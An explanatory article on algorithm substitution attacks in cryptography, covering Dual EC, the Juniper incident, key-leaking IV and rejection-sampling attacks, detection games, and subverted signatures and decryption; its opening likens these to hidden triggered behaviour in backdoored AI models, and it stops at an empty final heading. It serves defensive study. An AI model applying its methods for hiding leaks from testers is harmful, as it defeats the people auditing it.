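# Algorithm substitution attacks and subversion-resilient cryptography, and what they offer for backdoored AI models

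## What it means to substitute an algorithm

An algorithm substitution attack (ASA) replaces an honest cryptographic program with one that behaves the same way for its users but leaks their secrets to whoever planted it. The attacker is called the subverter, or "big brother" in the early papers. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) named the attack and formally defined it. Cryptographers have since worked out which schemes are vulnerable and what a user would have to trust to be safe. Anyone who runs an AI model that someone else trained has a similar worry, because the model may pass every test and still contain a hidden behaviour that only its maker can trigger.

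### The parts of a messaging program

For example, Alice and Bob might write to each other with a closed-source messaging program. The company ships compiled code, which runs on a phone but is very hard for a person to read. Before a message leaves Alice's phone, the program encrypts it by combining the readable text (the plaintext) with a key, a secret string of perhaps 128 bits, to produce a scrambled string (the ciphertext). In symmetric encryption, Bob's phone uses the same key to turn the ciphertext back into the plaintext.

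The two phones must first agree on that key, which they can do with public-key encryption. Bob's phone generates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anybody can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. Because public-key encryption is slow, programs mostly use it to agree on a symmetric key and then switch to symmetric encryption. A digital signature also uses a pair of keys. Alice's phone computes a string from a message and her private key. Anybody can check that string with her public key, but nobody without the private key could have produced it, so Bob can tell that the message came from Alice.

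If encryption were a fixed function of the key and the message, Alice's "yes" on Monday and her "yes" on Friday would produce the same ciphertext, and an eavesdropper would learn that the two answers agree without reading either. To prevent this, many programs draw a fresh random string for each message, called the initial value or IV, mix it into the encryption, and send it in the clear so that Bob's phone can decrypt the message. A counter that never repeats would also work. Encryption needs either randomness or a memory of what came before to keep messages private, and most of the trouble with ASAs comes from choosing randomness.

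Another tool is the pseudorandom function, a function F with a key K. Anybody who holds K can compute F on any input, and the same input always gives the same output. To anybody without K, the outputs look like the results of coin tosses. Designers build ciphers to have the same property, so a secret encrypted with a good cipher looks like noise.

"Looks like" here means "is computationally indistinguishable from," which is defined by a test. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee gives a tester outputs of F under a randomly chosen key, and on tails, truly random strings. The tester must say which. Blind guessing is right half the time, so cryptographers score a tester by its advantage, 2 × Pr[correct] − 1, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a tester who is always right. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable when every tester with a feasible amount of computing time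 has an advantage too small to matter. Computing time must be limited because a tester with unlimited time could try all 2^128 keys and see whether one of them produces the outputs. The tester must also not know the key K, because anyone who holds K can tell the outputs from random strings at once and may be able to read a message in them.

An ASA exploits that gap. Someone inside the company, or an intruder with access to its code, replaces the encryption routine. The new routine takes the same inputs but also contains a subversion key, which the subverter holds too. Where the original routine would draw a random IV, the new one encrypts Alice's key under the subversion key and sends the result in place of the IV. Bob's phone decrypts the message as usual. Alice, Bob and any expert watching the traffic see a random-looking string where they expect one, while the subverter recovers Alice's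 key from the network traffic. The specification may require a random IV, but Bellare and colleagues point out that nobody can ever confirm from the program's outside behaviour that the IV was random. Variable-length padding creates the same problem, because the amount of padding can carry information to the subverter. They call this "the danger of choice", meaning that a scheme can leak through any choice it leaves open and nobody can verify.

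### Where a backdoor can sit

A subverter can get at Alice's messages by changing the program, corrupting the standard it follows, or attacking whatever surrounds it.

Dual EC DRBG is the best-known example of a standard with a backdoor. It is a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that stretches a small secret state into a long stream of random-looking numbers for use as keys and IVs. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but there is no published feasible way to work out the multiplier from the result. The generator outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, where s is its secret state, and takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next state. If whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, they can reconstruct sQ from one output and multiply it by d to get sP,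 because d·sQ = s·dQ = sP. This gives them the next state and therefore every later output. The output omits two of the coordinate's 32 bytes, so the attacker must try about 65,000 candidates for sQ, which a computer can do quickly. An outsider who knows P and Q but not d cannot carry out this attack.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, announced this possibility in August 2007, a year after the US standards institute NIST had adopted the generator. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the points to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had supplied them. When a NIST cryptographer asked in 2004 where Q came from, a colleague answered that it was in essence the public key for some random private key, which is the number the attack needs.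 The colleague added that the NSA had blocked generating Q in a way that would have reassured outsiders. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in one of the company's products. NIST dropped the algorithm in *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014) and confirmed the removal in the final version a year later.

Whether the standard or the program has been subverted affects how the subversion can be detected. An auditor who compares a Dual EC program line by line with NIST's standard will find nothing wrong, because the program does what the standard requires. In an ASA, the standard is sound and the program departs from it, so the auditor has a correct reference to compare the program with. Much of the research on defences is about how to make that comparison or do without it.

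Closed-source software is the most obvious place for such a departure, but Bellare and colleagues do not think that publishing the source code rules it out. Cryptographic libraries such as OpenSSL are very complex, and few experts review them. Even clean source code can produce a subverted program if someone has tampered with the compiler, which translates source code into the form a machine runs. Hardware is even harder to check, because manufacturers often deliberately shield the inside of a chip from inspection.

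One real incident falls between the two cases. From 2008, Juniper Networks sold routers that encrypted traffic between offices using Dual EC with a point Q that Juniper had chosen. In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced that Q with another. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the router software and found that only a few constants had changed, namely the point and the answer that the generator's self-test expected. Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015. To check that the attack would work, the researchers bought a router, installed a point whose d they knew, and decrypted connections using only each connection's own recorded traffic. The weakness was in the design of the standard, but the attack was a substitution in a shipped product. It resembled an ASA in that only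 the holder of the new d could exploit it, and no measurement of the generator's output could have distinguished the altered version from the old one.

A subverter may also attack without changing the standard or the encryption routine. Malicious software on Alice's phone can copy her message before the program encrypts it. A thief can take keys from the company's servers. Even if the ciphertexts are faultless, the program can leak the key by encoding it in slight variations in when it sends them. Bellare and colleagues say that their model does not cover timing. Nor does it cover the wider protocol, in which the two sides exchange other random values before encryption starts. A proof that an encryption scheme resists ASAs rules out one kind of attack, but the subverter may just switch to another.

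### From missile silos to mass surveillance

The idea that a random value can carry a hidden message came out of arms control. In 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The protocol's messages needed digital signatures that the Soviet side could verify and the American side could not forge. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) recounts the discovery that such signatures could hide other information from anyone who inspected them.

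Simmons called this a subliminal channel. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains it with a scheme in which every message has two valid ciphertexts. An inspector who decrypts either one finds the agreed message and is satisfied. A confederate who can tell the two ciphertexts apart learns one extra bit from which one the sender picked.

Signatures offer far more room for a hidden message. In Taher ElGamal's scheme, the signer has a private key u and draws a random number r for each message m. Using a public prime p and a public base w, the signer computes x = w^r modulo p, solves m = ux + ry modulo p − 1 for y, and sends m, x and y. Simmons replaced r with a secret message. The signature still passes the public check, and an accomplice who knows u can recover the secret by solving the same equation for r, if y has an inverse modulo p − 1. The hidden channel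 can carry as many bits as the open one.

In Simmons's story, the sender knows about the deception. Adam Young and Moti Yung took the step that leads to ASAs in 1996, when they showed that a manufacturer could attack its own customers with a sealed cryptographic device that leaks its owner's secret key through its ordinary output. They named this kleptography. In their design, the device contains the manufacturer's public key but not the private key, so an engineer who opens it may discover the backdoor but cannot use it. Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015), in *Cliptography*, treat this work as the start of the field and stress how remarkable it is that the attack can succeed even though the subverted system's output is indistinguishable from that of a secure reference version.

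*The Design and Implementation of Protocol-based Hidden Key Recovery* (Goh, Boneh and colleagues, 2003) showed that such substitutions were practical on the internet. It describes a working version for SSL/TLS, the protocol that protects web pages, built with the OpenSSL library, a browser and a tool for recording network traffic. It also gives a design for SSH, which protects remote logins. Where a server would normally send a random value, it can send an encryption of the session's key instead, so whoever holds the recovery key can read the session as it happens. The altered programs worked with unaltered ones, and their traffic looked the same. Nobody could filter out the leak without breaking the protocol. The paper also raised the possibility that a government could persuade large software vendors to distribute such versions.

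Bellare and colleagues wrote that some cryptographers had dismissed kleptography as far-fetched, and that recent revelations made this dismissal look naïve. Their paper showed that most common symmetric encryption schemes are vulnerable to ASAs. It also proved that certain schemes resist them, which earlier work on backdoors had not done.

### What the 2013 disclosures established

The revelations came from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had copied thousands of classified documents. In September 2013, *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* (Ball, Borger and colleagues) reported that the agency had worked with technology companies to build entry points into products, hacked computers to take messages before they were encrypted, and used its influence to weaken international standards.

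One of the documents, *SIGINT Enabling*, is part of the agency's budget request for fiscal year 2013. The agency requested $254.9 million for work that included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards for public-key technology. To consumers and other adversaries, according to the document, "the systems' security remains intact". A year later, cryptographers formalised a similar aim, which was to create a weakness that one party can exploit and no one else can detect.

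The documents establish that a well-funded agency wanted such weaknesses and was paying for them. They give much less detail about its methods, and they do not identify the companies that built in entry points. Ball and colleagues report that the agency had found ways into some encryption chips, either with the chipmakers' help or through existing flaws, and only the former would be a planted backdoor. The reporting is careful even about Dual EC. The article never names the generator, but it describes a 2006 standard with a flaw that two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007, and says that NSA memos "appear to confirm" that the agency engineered the flaw. The US intelligence director's office replied that the NSA's codebreaking mission was no secret, and objected to the publication of details.

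Bellare and colleagues say they do not know whether agencies used ASAs to read TLS-encrypted web traffic, have no evidence either way, and hope others will look for some. So in 2014 the case for studying ASAs rested on the agencies' motive and budget, and on a demonstration that such attacks were possible. The Juniper incident, which came to light in 2015, strengthened the case. Someone had altered a product that the US government used in a way that no output test could detect, though the change was to a random number generator and not to the encryption routine.

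### What the defences trust

The published defences fall into four families, according to what the user trusts instead of the program. Deterministic schemes with unique ciphertexts leave the program no choices in which to hide a message, but the user must trust that the subverter will never risk a ciphertext that an honest receiver fails to decrypt. With a reverse firewall, the user trusts a separate device between their machine and the network. The device alters outgoing messages, usually by replacing their random parts with fresh randomness, so that a subverted machine cannot leak information. Watchdogs are testers who compare the program with its specification before or during use. The user must trust the tester and often a few small operations, such as an addition, that join the tested parts together. Self-guarding schemes rely on an initial period when the program is still honest. They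 collect samples during that period and use them to neutralise a later substitution.

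## How a subverted program leaks a key without being noticed

To judge whether a defence works, we first have to define a successful attack. The subverter wants to learn Alice's key without being noticed, and these two aims conflict. A program that simply attached the key to every message would leak all of it, but Bob's phone would fail to decrypt the messages, and he and Alice would start asking questions. A program that encrypted correctly would arouse no suspicion, but it would leak nothing. Bellare and colleagues defined a measure for each aim and showed that, against most common encryption schemes, a subverter can score almost perfectly on both.

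### The detection game and the surveillance game

The model starts from an honest encryption routine, which takes a user's key K and a message and returns a ciphertext. The subverted routine takes the same inputs, plus the subversion key and a public label for the user, such as a network address. It may also keep state between messages, even if the honest routine does not.

Every subversion in the model must meet a condition called decryptability. For every key and every sequence of messages, Bob's unaltered decryption routine, given only K, must always recover exactly what Alice wrote from the subverted ciphertexts. Bellare and colleagues regard this as the minimum a careful subverter would require, because garbled messages would probably reveal the attack.

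It is harder for a subverted program to pass as honest under closer inspection, and the detection game measures how well it does. A referee picks a random subversion key and tosses a coin to decide whether the honest or the subverted routine will run. The tester can ask for the keys of as many users as they like, have messages of their choice encrypted under those keys, and study the ciphertexts, but they never see the subversion key or the code. They then guess which routine was running. How much better they do than chance is called the detection advantage, and a subversion is undetectable if this advantage is negligible for every tester with a feasible amount of computing time.

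In the surveillance game, the referee, the coin and the encryption work as before, but the player is now the subverter, who holds the subversion key but not the users' keys. The subverter's advantage in this game is called the surveillance advantage.

Bellare and colleagues wanted a strong definition of safety, so they gave the subverter an easy task. The subverter only has to tell which routine is running, and one who cannot do that cannot get a key out of the program either. For their own attacks, Bellare and colleagues set a much harder goal, and they recover the whole key.

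Without decryptability, no encryption scheme could count as safe in the surveillance game. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks on Symmetric Encryption* (Carnemolla and Di Raimondo, 2024) gives the example of a subverted routine that adds a 0 to the end of each ciphertext. The subverter would recognise the output every time, whatever the scheme. Decryptability excludes this routine because the honest decryption routine would fail on the extra bit.

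A small detection advantage means that nobody can find the subversion through any analysis of the program's inputs and outputs, so the only way left is to take the program apart. A large value is much less informative, because the winning tester may rely on knowing what to look for, and real users might still miss the attack.

The number of users also matters more for detection than for surveillance. If a scheme resists surveillance of one user, watching many users multiplies the subverter's advantage by at most the number of users. No such bound holds for detection. Suppose a program's first IV depended only on the subversion key. A single user would see one random-looking string, but two users who compared their first IVs would find that they were identical.

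### Hiding the key in the IV

The simplest attack, which builds on the key-recovery work of Goh and colleagues, sends Alice's encrypted key in place of the IV. The encrypted key is the same string every time, so anyone watching the traffic would notice the repetition if the program sent it with every message. Adding randomness to the encrypted key would make it too long to fit in one IV. Bellare and colleagues therefore let the program keep a counter, so that it replaces only the first IV and generates the later ones normally. A subverter who intercepts that first ciphertext decrypts the IV, obtains K, and can read everything Alice encrypts under it.

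Alice cannot detect this even though she knows K. She may even suspect that the IV is an encryption of K, but to check she would need the subversion key. For an IV of n bits and a tester who asks for the keys of q users, the detection advantage is at most

q²/2ⁿ + (the advantage against the cipher).

The first term covers the chance that two users have the same key, which would make their first IVs match. With a billion users and a 128-bit IV, it is about 2^−68. The second term is the advantage that someone with similar computing time could have in distinguishing the cipher's outputs from random strings. A tester who reliably detected the substitution would therefore have broken the cipher.

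A second version doesn't need the counter. For each message, the program picks a random position in Alice's key. It builds a block from the key bit at that position, the position itself and random padding, and encrypts the block under the subversion key to make the IV. With a 128-bit key and a 128-bit IV, the block has 1 bit of key, 7 bits for the position and 120 bits of padding. The subverter decrypts the IV and learns, say, that bit 57 of the key is a 1. The padding makes the IVs differ even when the program picks the same position twice.

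This version needs far more ciphertexts because the program keeps picking positions it has already leaked. Collecting all k bits of a key takes about k ln k ciphertexts, or roughly 620 for a 128-bit key. Repeats slow the process just as they do when collecting a full set of picture cards from cereal packets. *Substitution Attacks against Message Authentication* (Armour and Poettering, 2019) gives the exact formula for the average, which here is 128 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/128), or about 695. The rougher figure is a little low because after 620 ciphertexts the subverter is still missing one bit on average.

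The second version is still very hard to detect. The first term of the bound becomes q²/2^120, where q now counts encryptions, so the term is about 2^−80 for a tester who examines a million ciphertexts.

Both versions work only against schemes that reveal their IV, meaning that anyone can read the IV off the ciphertext. Cipher block chaining with a random IV and counter mode with a random starting point, two standard ways of encrypting long messages with a block cipher, both reveal it. Other schemes encrypt the IV or otherwise hide it, and the subverter needs a different method against those.

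### Choosing among honest ciphertexts

In the biased-ciphertext attack, the subverted program chooses among ciphertexts that the honest program could have sent, and it inserts nothing into the message.

The subverted program chooses which ciphertext to send using a pseudorandom function F, keyed with the subversion key, that returns a single bit. Suppose that Alice's key begins 1, 0. For her first message, the program draws some randomness, encrypts the message in the normal way and computes F on the ciphertext. If the result is 1, it sends the ciphertext; otherwise it discards the ciphertext and tries again with new randomness. For her second message, it repeats this process until F returns 0. The subverter computes F on each intercepted ciphertext to recover Alice's key one bit at a time, so 128 ciphertexts carry a 128-bit key. The subverter does not need to know or influence what Alice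 writes.

About half of all ciphertexts give the right bit, so the program needs two attempts on average. Hodges and Stebila (2021), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks*, treat the resulting delay as a possible sign of subversion. The 2014 model does not cover timing.

Alice cannot see the bias, even though she knows her own key. Her key starts with 1, so she knows that F must give 1 on her first ciphertext. If she could compute F, she would catch the program within a few dozen messages, because with an honest program F would match her key bits only half the time. But she does not have the subversion key, so she cannot tell which ciphertexts count as 1 and which as 0.

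Bellare and colleagues prove this by counting. They assume that the scheme is coin-injective, meaning that each of the d random values it can draw for a message produces a different ciphertext. A tester without the subversion key cannot tell F from a truly random function, so we can treat F's output for each of the d possible ciphertexts as a fair coin toss. The program then picks at random among the ciphertexts whose toss matches the key bit. This procedure treats all d ciphertexts alike, so each is equally likely to be sent.

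The procedure can fail in only one way, which is that none of the d coins matches. This happens with probability 2^−d. Each ciphertext therefore has probability (1 − 2^−d)/d of going out, where an honest program would give it 1/d. The two programs differ by 2^−d for each message. Over q encryptions, the detection advantage is at most

q/2^d + (the advantage against F).

F's input also includes the message counter and the user's label, so every message gets a fresh set of coin tosses and the tester cannot work out how F behaves by watching for longer.

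Because d sits in the exponent, a scheme needs very little randomness to be vulnerable. If it draws 3 random bits per message, then d = 8 and the program gets stuck once in 256 messages on average, which a patient tester might notice. With 7 random bits, d = 128, and a tester who studied a trillion ciphertexts would gain at most about 3 × 10^−27 from the first term. The subverter can also expect to recover the key, because the chance that at least one of its k bits is wrong is at most k/2^d, plus a small allowance for F not being truly random. For a 128-bit key and 7 random bits, k/2^d is 2^−121. Real schemes typically draw 96 to 128 random bits.

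### Resets and reverse engineering

So far the tester has let the program run without resetting it. Real machines do get reset, for example when a phone reboots or when an administrator copies a virtual machine and starts the copy from the same point. If a subverted program keeps a memory, a reset can make it repeat itself.

The IV attack with a counter is easy to catch by resetting the program, because each reset restarts the counter and the program sends the same IV again. Bellare and colleagues acknowledge this but note that a user might blame the repeated IV on a faulty random number generator. The version without a counter has no state to reset, so this test does not catch it.

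The biased-ciphertext attack also keeps a counter, but a reset does less damage to it. The program leaks the same key bit again, but with new randomness, so it normally sends a different ciphertext. The risk of detection depends on how much randomness the scheme uses. Suppose it draws only 7 bits, and a tester resets the machine a thousand times, encrypting the same message after each reset. An honest program would almost certainly produce all 128 possible ciphertexts. The subverted program would produce only about 64, because with the counter back at its old value, F rejects the same half every time. With 128 bits of randomness, the program still uses only half of the possible ciphertexts, but no tester could collect enough to notice that the rest are missing. Bellare and colleagues concluded, without proving it, that a reset would probably not expose the attack in schemes with plenty of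 randomness.

In 2015 Bellare, Joseph Jaeger and Daniel Kane proposed a stricter test. As Carnemolla and Di Raimondo explain, the tester in the earlier game sees only what a receiver would see. A sender can do more, since the program runs on the sender's own device. Bellare, Jaeger and Kane therefore let the tester choose the keys, inspect anything the program stores between runs, and reset it at will. They called a subversion that passes this test strongly undetectable. If the honest routine stores nothing between runs, the subverted one must store nothing either, because the tester would detect it.

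The attack does this by making F return a position in the key as well as a bit. The program re-encrypts until the bit matches Alice's key at that position, or until it reaches a fixed number of attempts and sends what it has. The subverter computes F on each ciphertext to learn the bit and its position. As with the counter-free IV attack, the positions come up at random, so a 128-bit key takes about 700 ciphertexts on average. For a k-bit key, the chance that some position never comes up in q ciphertexts is at most k·e^(−q/k), or about 1 in 48,000 for a 128-bit key and 2,000 ciphertexts. The attack also no longer requires different random values to give different ciphertexts, and it works on any scheme with enough randomness.

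Bellare, Jaeger and Kane also changed what counts as a successful attack. In their game, the subverter must recover the user's entire key and cannot choose the messages. This makes a successful attack more convincing, because the task is harder and closer to real eavesdropping. The harder task also makes security in this game a weaker guarantee for defenders, since a scheme that protects its key might still leak something else.

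They also wrote that resetting the program exposes the 2014 biased-ciphertext attack, and Armour and Poettering, among others, repeated this. Hodges and Stebila showed that this is wrong for schemes with ample randomness. They let the tester return the program to any earlier state, as someone with copies of a virtual machine could, and proved that the attack stays undetectable. Their bound on the tester's advantage depends on the number of encryptions, the number of attempts per encryption and the scheme's min-entropy, which measures how unpredictable its ciphertexts are. For a billion encryptions with up to eight attempts each and 128 bits of min-entropy, the advantage is below 2^−60, leaving aside the term for F. With 7 bits, the bound exceeds 1 after a dozen encryptions and so guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the test that counts ciphertexts.

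Three other published attacks that keep a memory, two on digital signatures and one on key exchange, fared much worse. Hodges and Stebila found that the right reset makes each program produce the same output twice, which an honest program would almost never do. For two of the three, the tester needs only three outputs and a single reset. Detection depends on whether the program draws fresh randomness after a reset or computes its next output from what it remembers. The amount it remembers doesn't matter, though some of the attacks' designers had defended them on the grounds that this amount was very small.

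Even for the attacks that survive a reset, the proofs of undetectability no longer apply if the machine also reuses its old random numbers, as Bellare and colleagues point out for their own attacks.

In all of the attacks above, the key inside the program is also the key that reads the leak, so an engineer who extracted it from one phone could spy on every user whose program contains the same key. Bellare and colleagues suggested embedding only a public key, as in Young and Yung's sealed devices, but left open how to do this for symmetric encryption. Hodges and Stebila built two such attacks. In one, even a tester who has the embedded key cannot tell the subverted outputs from honest ones, and the subverter needs about 400 ciphertexts. The other slows the program down less but needs about 2,600 ciphertexts, and someone with the embedded key may be able to tell that the program is subverted,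 though they still cannot use the leak.

### Substitution as steganography

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside communication that looks ordinary. Simmons's work on subliminal channels helped to found it as a modern subject. In *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective*, Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2017) proved that ASAs correspond exactly to steganography.

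In the standard model of steganography, a channel produces innocent documents. A sender who shares a secret key with a receiver sends documents that carry a hidden message, and a warden tries to tell them from innocent ones. In an ASA, the innocent documents are the ciphertexts that the honest program would produce for a given key and messages, the hidden message is Alice's key, and the warden is the tester in the detection game. Berndt and Liśkiewicz show that an undetectable and reliable ASA against an encryption scheme exists if and only if a secure and reliable steganographic system exists for that scheme's channel.

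In the proof, a subverted program can run a steganographic system, calling the honest encryption routine whenever the system needs a sample document. Conversely, a steganographer can run a subverted program and send its ciphertexts. The biased-ciphertext attack is a method that steganographers already knew as rejection sampling, in which the sender draws documents from the channel until one carries the right hidden bits.

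Results about hidden messages therefore also apply to leaked keys, including limits on how much a program can leak. If encryption uses 10 bits of randomness, one ciphertext can reliably carry at most 10 leaked bits, because the program has only 2^10 ciphertexts to choose from. If encryption is deterministic, the program has only one honest ciphertext for each message, so it cannot leak anything without departing from the honest output. Berndt and Liśkiewicz require the leak to work whatever messages the user sends, which excludes programs that misbehave only on a secret trigger input.

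Rejection sampling can leak only a small number of bits per ciphertext, even when the scheme has 128 bits of randomness, which would seem enough to hold a whole key. To send b bits at once, the program must find a ciphertext on which F gives exactly those b bits, and this takes about 2^b attempts. Sending ten bits takes about a thousand encryptions, and sending 128 is infeasible.

Berndt and Liśkiewicz prove that every universal attack faces the same obstacle. A universal attack works on any encryption scheme and uses the honest encryption routine without looking inside it. Such an attack can leak at most a constant times log κ bits per ciphertext, where κ is the security parameter, which in their model is also the key length. Their proof uses encryption schemes that attach a digital signature to each ciphertext. The subverted program cannot forge these signatures, so it can send only ciphertexts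 that it got from the honest routine. It has time to request only a limited number of them, which limits how much information its choice among them can carry.

The IV attack with a counter avoids this limit. It leaks 128 bits in a single ciphertext because its designer knows where the scheme puts the IV and can write there directly. This matters when each key encrypts only a few messages. If Alice's program changes keys after every 50 messages, an attack that leaks one bit per ciphertext can't leak a full 128-bit key, while the IV attack leaks it in the first message.

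### The danger of choice

All of these attacks exploit choices that the encryption scheme leaves to the program. Bellare and colleagues conclude that users should replace stateless randomised encryption with deterministic encryption in which both sides keep a counter. They also blame the way people write standards, because protocols often leave options open to suit different vendors or settle political disagreements.

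This goes against long-standing practice in cryptography. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali warned that deterministic public-key encryption reveals repeated messages and lets an eavesdropper test a guess by encrypting it. Randomness became the usual remedy, but Bellare and colleagues answer that a counter is enough when two parties share a key and keep an open connection. A counter also makes software easier to test, because there is only one correct output to compare with, and the program needs no more random numbers once it has a key. But the receiver also has to keep state, and the two sides have to stay synchronized.

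The usual security proofs don't help identify schemes that resist ASAs. A proof that a scheme keeps messages private assumes that the attacker does not know K. In an ASA, the attacker's code runs on Alice's phone, where it can use K to craft ciphertexts that no outsider could make. Since this code doesn't have to guess the key, resistance has to come from limiting how many ciphertexts the receiver would accept.

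Determinism alone is not enough to prevent leaks. An honest deterministic program sends only one ciphertext for a given message, key and counter, but the receiver's program might accept others, and a subverted program could leak the key through its choice among them. Bellare and colleagues therefore require unique ciphertexts, so that the receiver accepts only one. Their guarantee still depends on decryptability. In *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (2015), Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering object that a real subverter might risk a very rare decryption failure.

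## Subverted signatures, receivers, protocols and public algorithms

Deterministic encryption with unique ciphertexts protects only the routine that encrypts Alice's messages. Her phone also has routines that sign messages, decrypt Bob's replies and check that websites are genuine, and a subverter can replace any of them. Since 2015 cryptographers have found attacks on all three, and some defeat defences that looked complete when encryption was the only target.

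### Signatures

A leaked signing key can do more damage than a leaked encryption key. When Alice's browser connects to her bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to the bank. If the authority's signing program leaks its key, the subverter can issue a false certificate in the bank's name, sit between Alice and the bank, and read everything she sends, however good the encryption is. In *Subversion-Resilient Signatures*, Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015) worked out which signature schemes a subverter can attack.

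Their model gives the subverter more power than the 2014 encryption model did. The subverter sees the user's public key before deciding how to change the signing program, and can replace the program repeatedly while watching the results, as malware could. To win, the subverter must forge a signature on a message that no version of the program has signed.

The biased-ciphertext attack also works on signatures, but it needs about 7 random bits per signature to stay hidden. The Katz–Wang signature scheme uses only one, so a subverted program would have just two signatures to choose from, and a quarter of the time neither would carry the right key bit. Schemes with so little randomness might therefore have been safe.

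Ateniese and colleagues ruled this out with a second attack. It works on any coin-extractable scheme, meaning one where anyone can recover the signer's random bits from a signature and the public key. The subverter gives the program a secret random string as long as the signing key. Where the honest program would use random bits, the subverted one uses the next few bits of the signing key, flipping each bit that lines up with a 1 in the secret string. The resulting bits are distributed exactly like random ones, so a tester has zero detection advantage, even with the signing key and unlimited computing time. The subverter extracts the bits from the signatures and undoes the flips to recover the key. Leaking a 2,048-bit key takes 2,048 signatures if each uses one random bit, and 16 if each uses 128.

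The program has to remember how much of the string it has used, so repeated resets expose it. Another version needs no memory because the message determines which part of the key leaks, but the subverter must then control what the user signs.

Coin-extractable schemes include PSS, a common way of signing with RSA. Ateniese and colleagues concluded that the signature schemes then in use for certificates, TLS and SSH were all vulnerable.

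Their remedy is a scheme with unique signatures, the counterpart of unique ciphertexts. Each message has only one signature that passes the public check, so a subverted program that always produces valid signatures can't leak information through its choice of signature. RSA with a full-domain hash, a fast and long-established scheme, has this property. It doesn't need the counter that deterministic encryption needs, because a signature doesn't have to hide whether Alice has signed the same message before.

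As with encryption, determinism alone is not enough to prevent substitution. EdDSA, a standard signature scheme, computes its "random" number from the key and the message, but the public check would accept other signatures too. Bellare, Riepel and Shea (2025), in *Public-Algorithm Substitution Attacks*, write that the earlier attacks on signing do not work against such schemes, while Ateniese and colleagues say that theirs work against some of them. They probably disagree because they assume different testers. A tester who holds the signing key can recompute the expected signature and notice the substitution, but one who has only the public key, like any customer of a certificate authority, cannot.

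Unique signatures also depend on the subverted program never producing an invalid signature. A program could sign correctly except on one secret message, for which it outputs the signing key. Testers would almost never try that message, and no scheme with many possible messages can prevent the attack if the subverter can get a signature on it. Ateniese and colleagues prove that unique signatures remain unforgeable if the subverter sees signatures only on random messages. This is enough for a login protocol in which the server sends a random challenge and the user signs it.

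### Message authentication and subverted receivers

When Alice and Bob share a key, they can authenticate messages with less computation than signatures need. Alice's program computes a short tag from the key and the message, and Bob's program recomputes the tag and compares. In practice these schemes are deterministic, so a subverter has no randomness to bias. Armour and Poettering still found attacks that leak the key through either the program that makes the tags or the one that checks them. A subverter with the key can forge a tag on any message. If the tags protect software updates, the subverter can send Alice an update that replaces a clean encryption routine with a subverted one.

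Armour and Poettering, in *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, attacked the receiver of encrypted messages, whereas earlier work on ASAs had assumed that the subverter targets the sender. They studied authenticated encryption, which combines encryption with a tag, so that Bob's program either returns the message or rejects the ciphertext. An eavesdropper can often see which happened, for example because Alice's device automatically resends a packet that Bob's dropped.

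In the passive version of the attack, Bob's program sometimes rejects a genuine message. As in Bellare, Jaeger and Kane's attack on encryption, a pseudorandom function turns the ciphertext into a position in the key and a bit, which here serves as a guess at the key bit in that position. If the guess is right, the program rejects the message with some fixed probability; otherwise it decrypts the message as usual. The subverter therefore learns one bit of the key from each rejection.

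With the probability set to 10%, recovering a 128-bit key should take about 13,900 messages on average. Armour and Poettering ran the attack 10,000 times against AES-GCM, a widely used authenticated encryption scheme, and the average was within 0.1% of the prediction.

The passive attack is undetectable in the earlier models only because they don't include tests of decryption. At the 10% setting, Bob's program rejects about one genuine message in 20, so a tester who fed it correct ciphertexts would probably see a failure within the first 14. The subverter can make rejections rarer, but the attack still needs about 700 of them and so takes proportionally longer. The attack is realistic only where users already expect some messages to fail.

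The active version is much harder to detect because it handles genuine messages correctly. The subverter intercepts a ciphertext, scrambles it using the subversion key and sends the result to Bob. An honest program would reject it as a forgery. The subverted program unscrambles it, then accepts or rejects it depending on one bit of Bob's key. The subverter can tell in advance which bit a ciphertext would reveal and skips those that would reveal a bit they already know. The attack therefore needs about 700 intercepted ciphertexts on average but only 128 forgeries.

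A tester without the subversion key could detect the attack only by finding, by chance, a forgery that the program accepts. With a 128-bit tag, a billion attempts give a detection advantage of about 2^−98, ignoring a small term for the cipher that does the scrambling. The attack would suit an agency that stores everyone's traffic and later becomes interested in Alice and Bob, because the key would unlock their stored messages in both directions.

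Armour and Poettering point out that their results contradict earlier claims that GCM and similar schemes resist ASAs when both sides keep a counter. The earlier proofs implicitly assumed that the receiver's program would still reject forgeries. In both versions of this attack, Alice's program is not subverted and her ciphertexts are exactly what the specification requires. Making her program deterministic, or sanitizing its output before it reaches the network, therefore does not stop the leak.

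Hiding rejections from the network would block the attack as described, although a subverted receiver could still send signals through the timing of its later messages. Longer keys may not help either, because AES-GCM relies on an internal 128-bit value even when its key has 256 bits. A subverter who learns that value can alter a ciphertext so that it still passes the check, and can recover the message if they can get the altered version decrypted. Armour and Poettering later extended the approach to public-key encryption and any other scheme in which the receiver holds a secret key.

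### TLS, WireGuard and Signal

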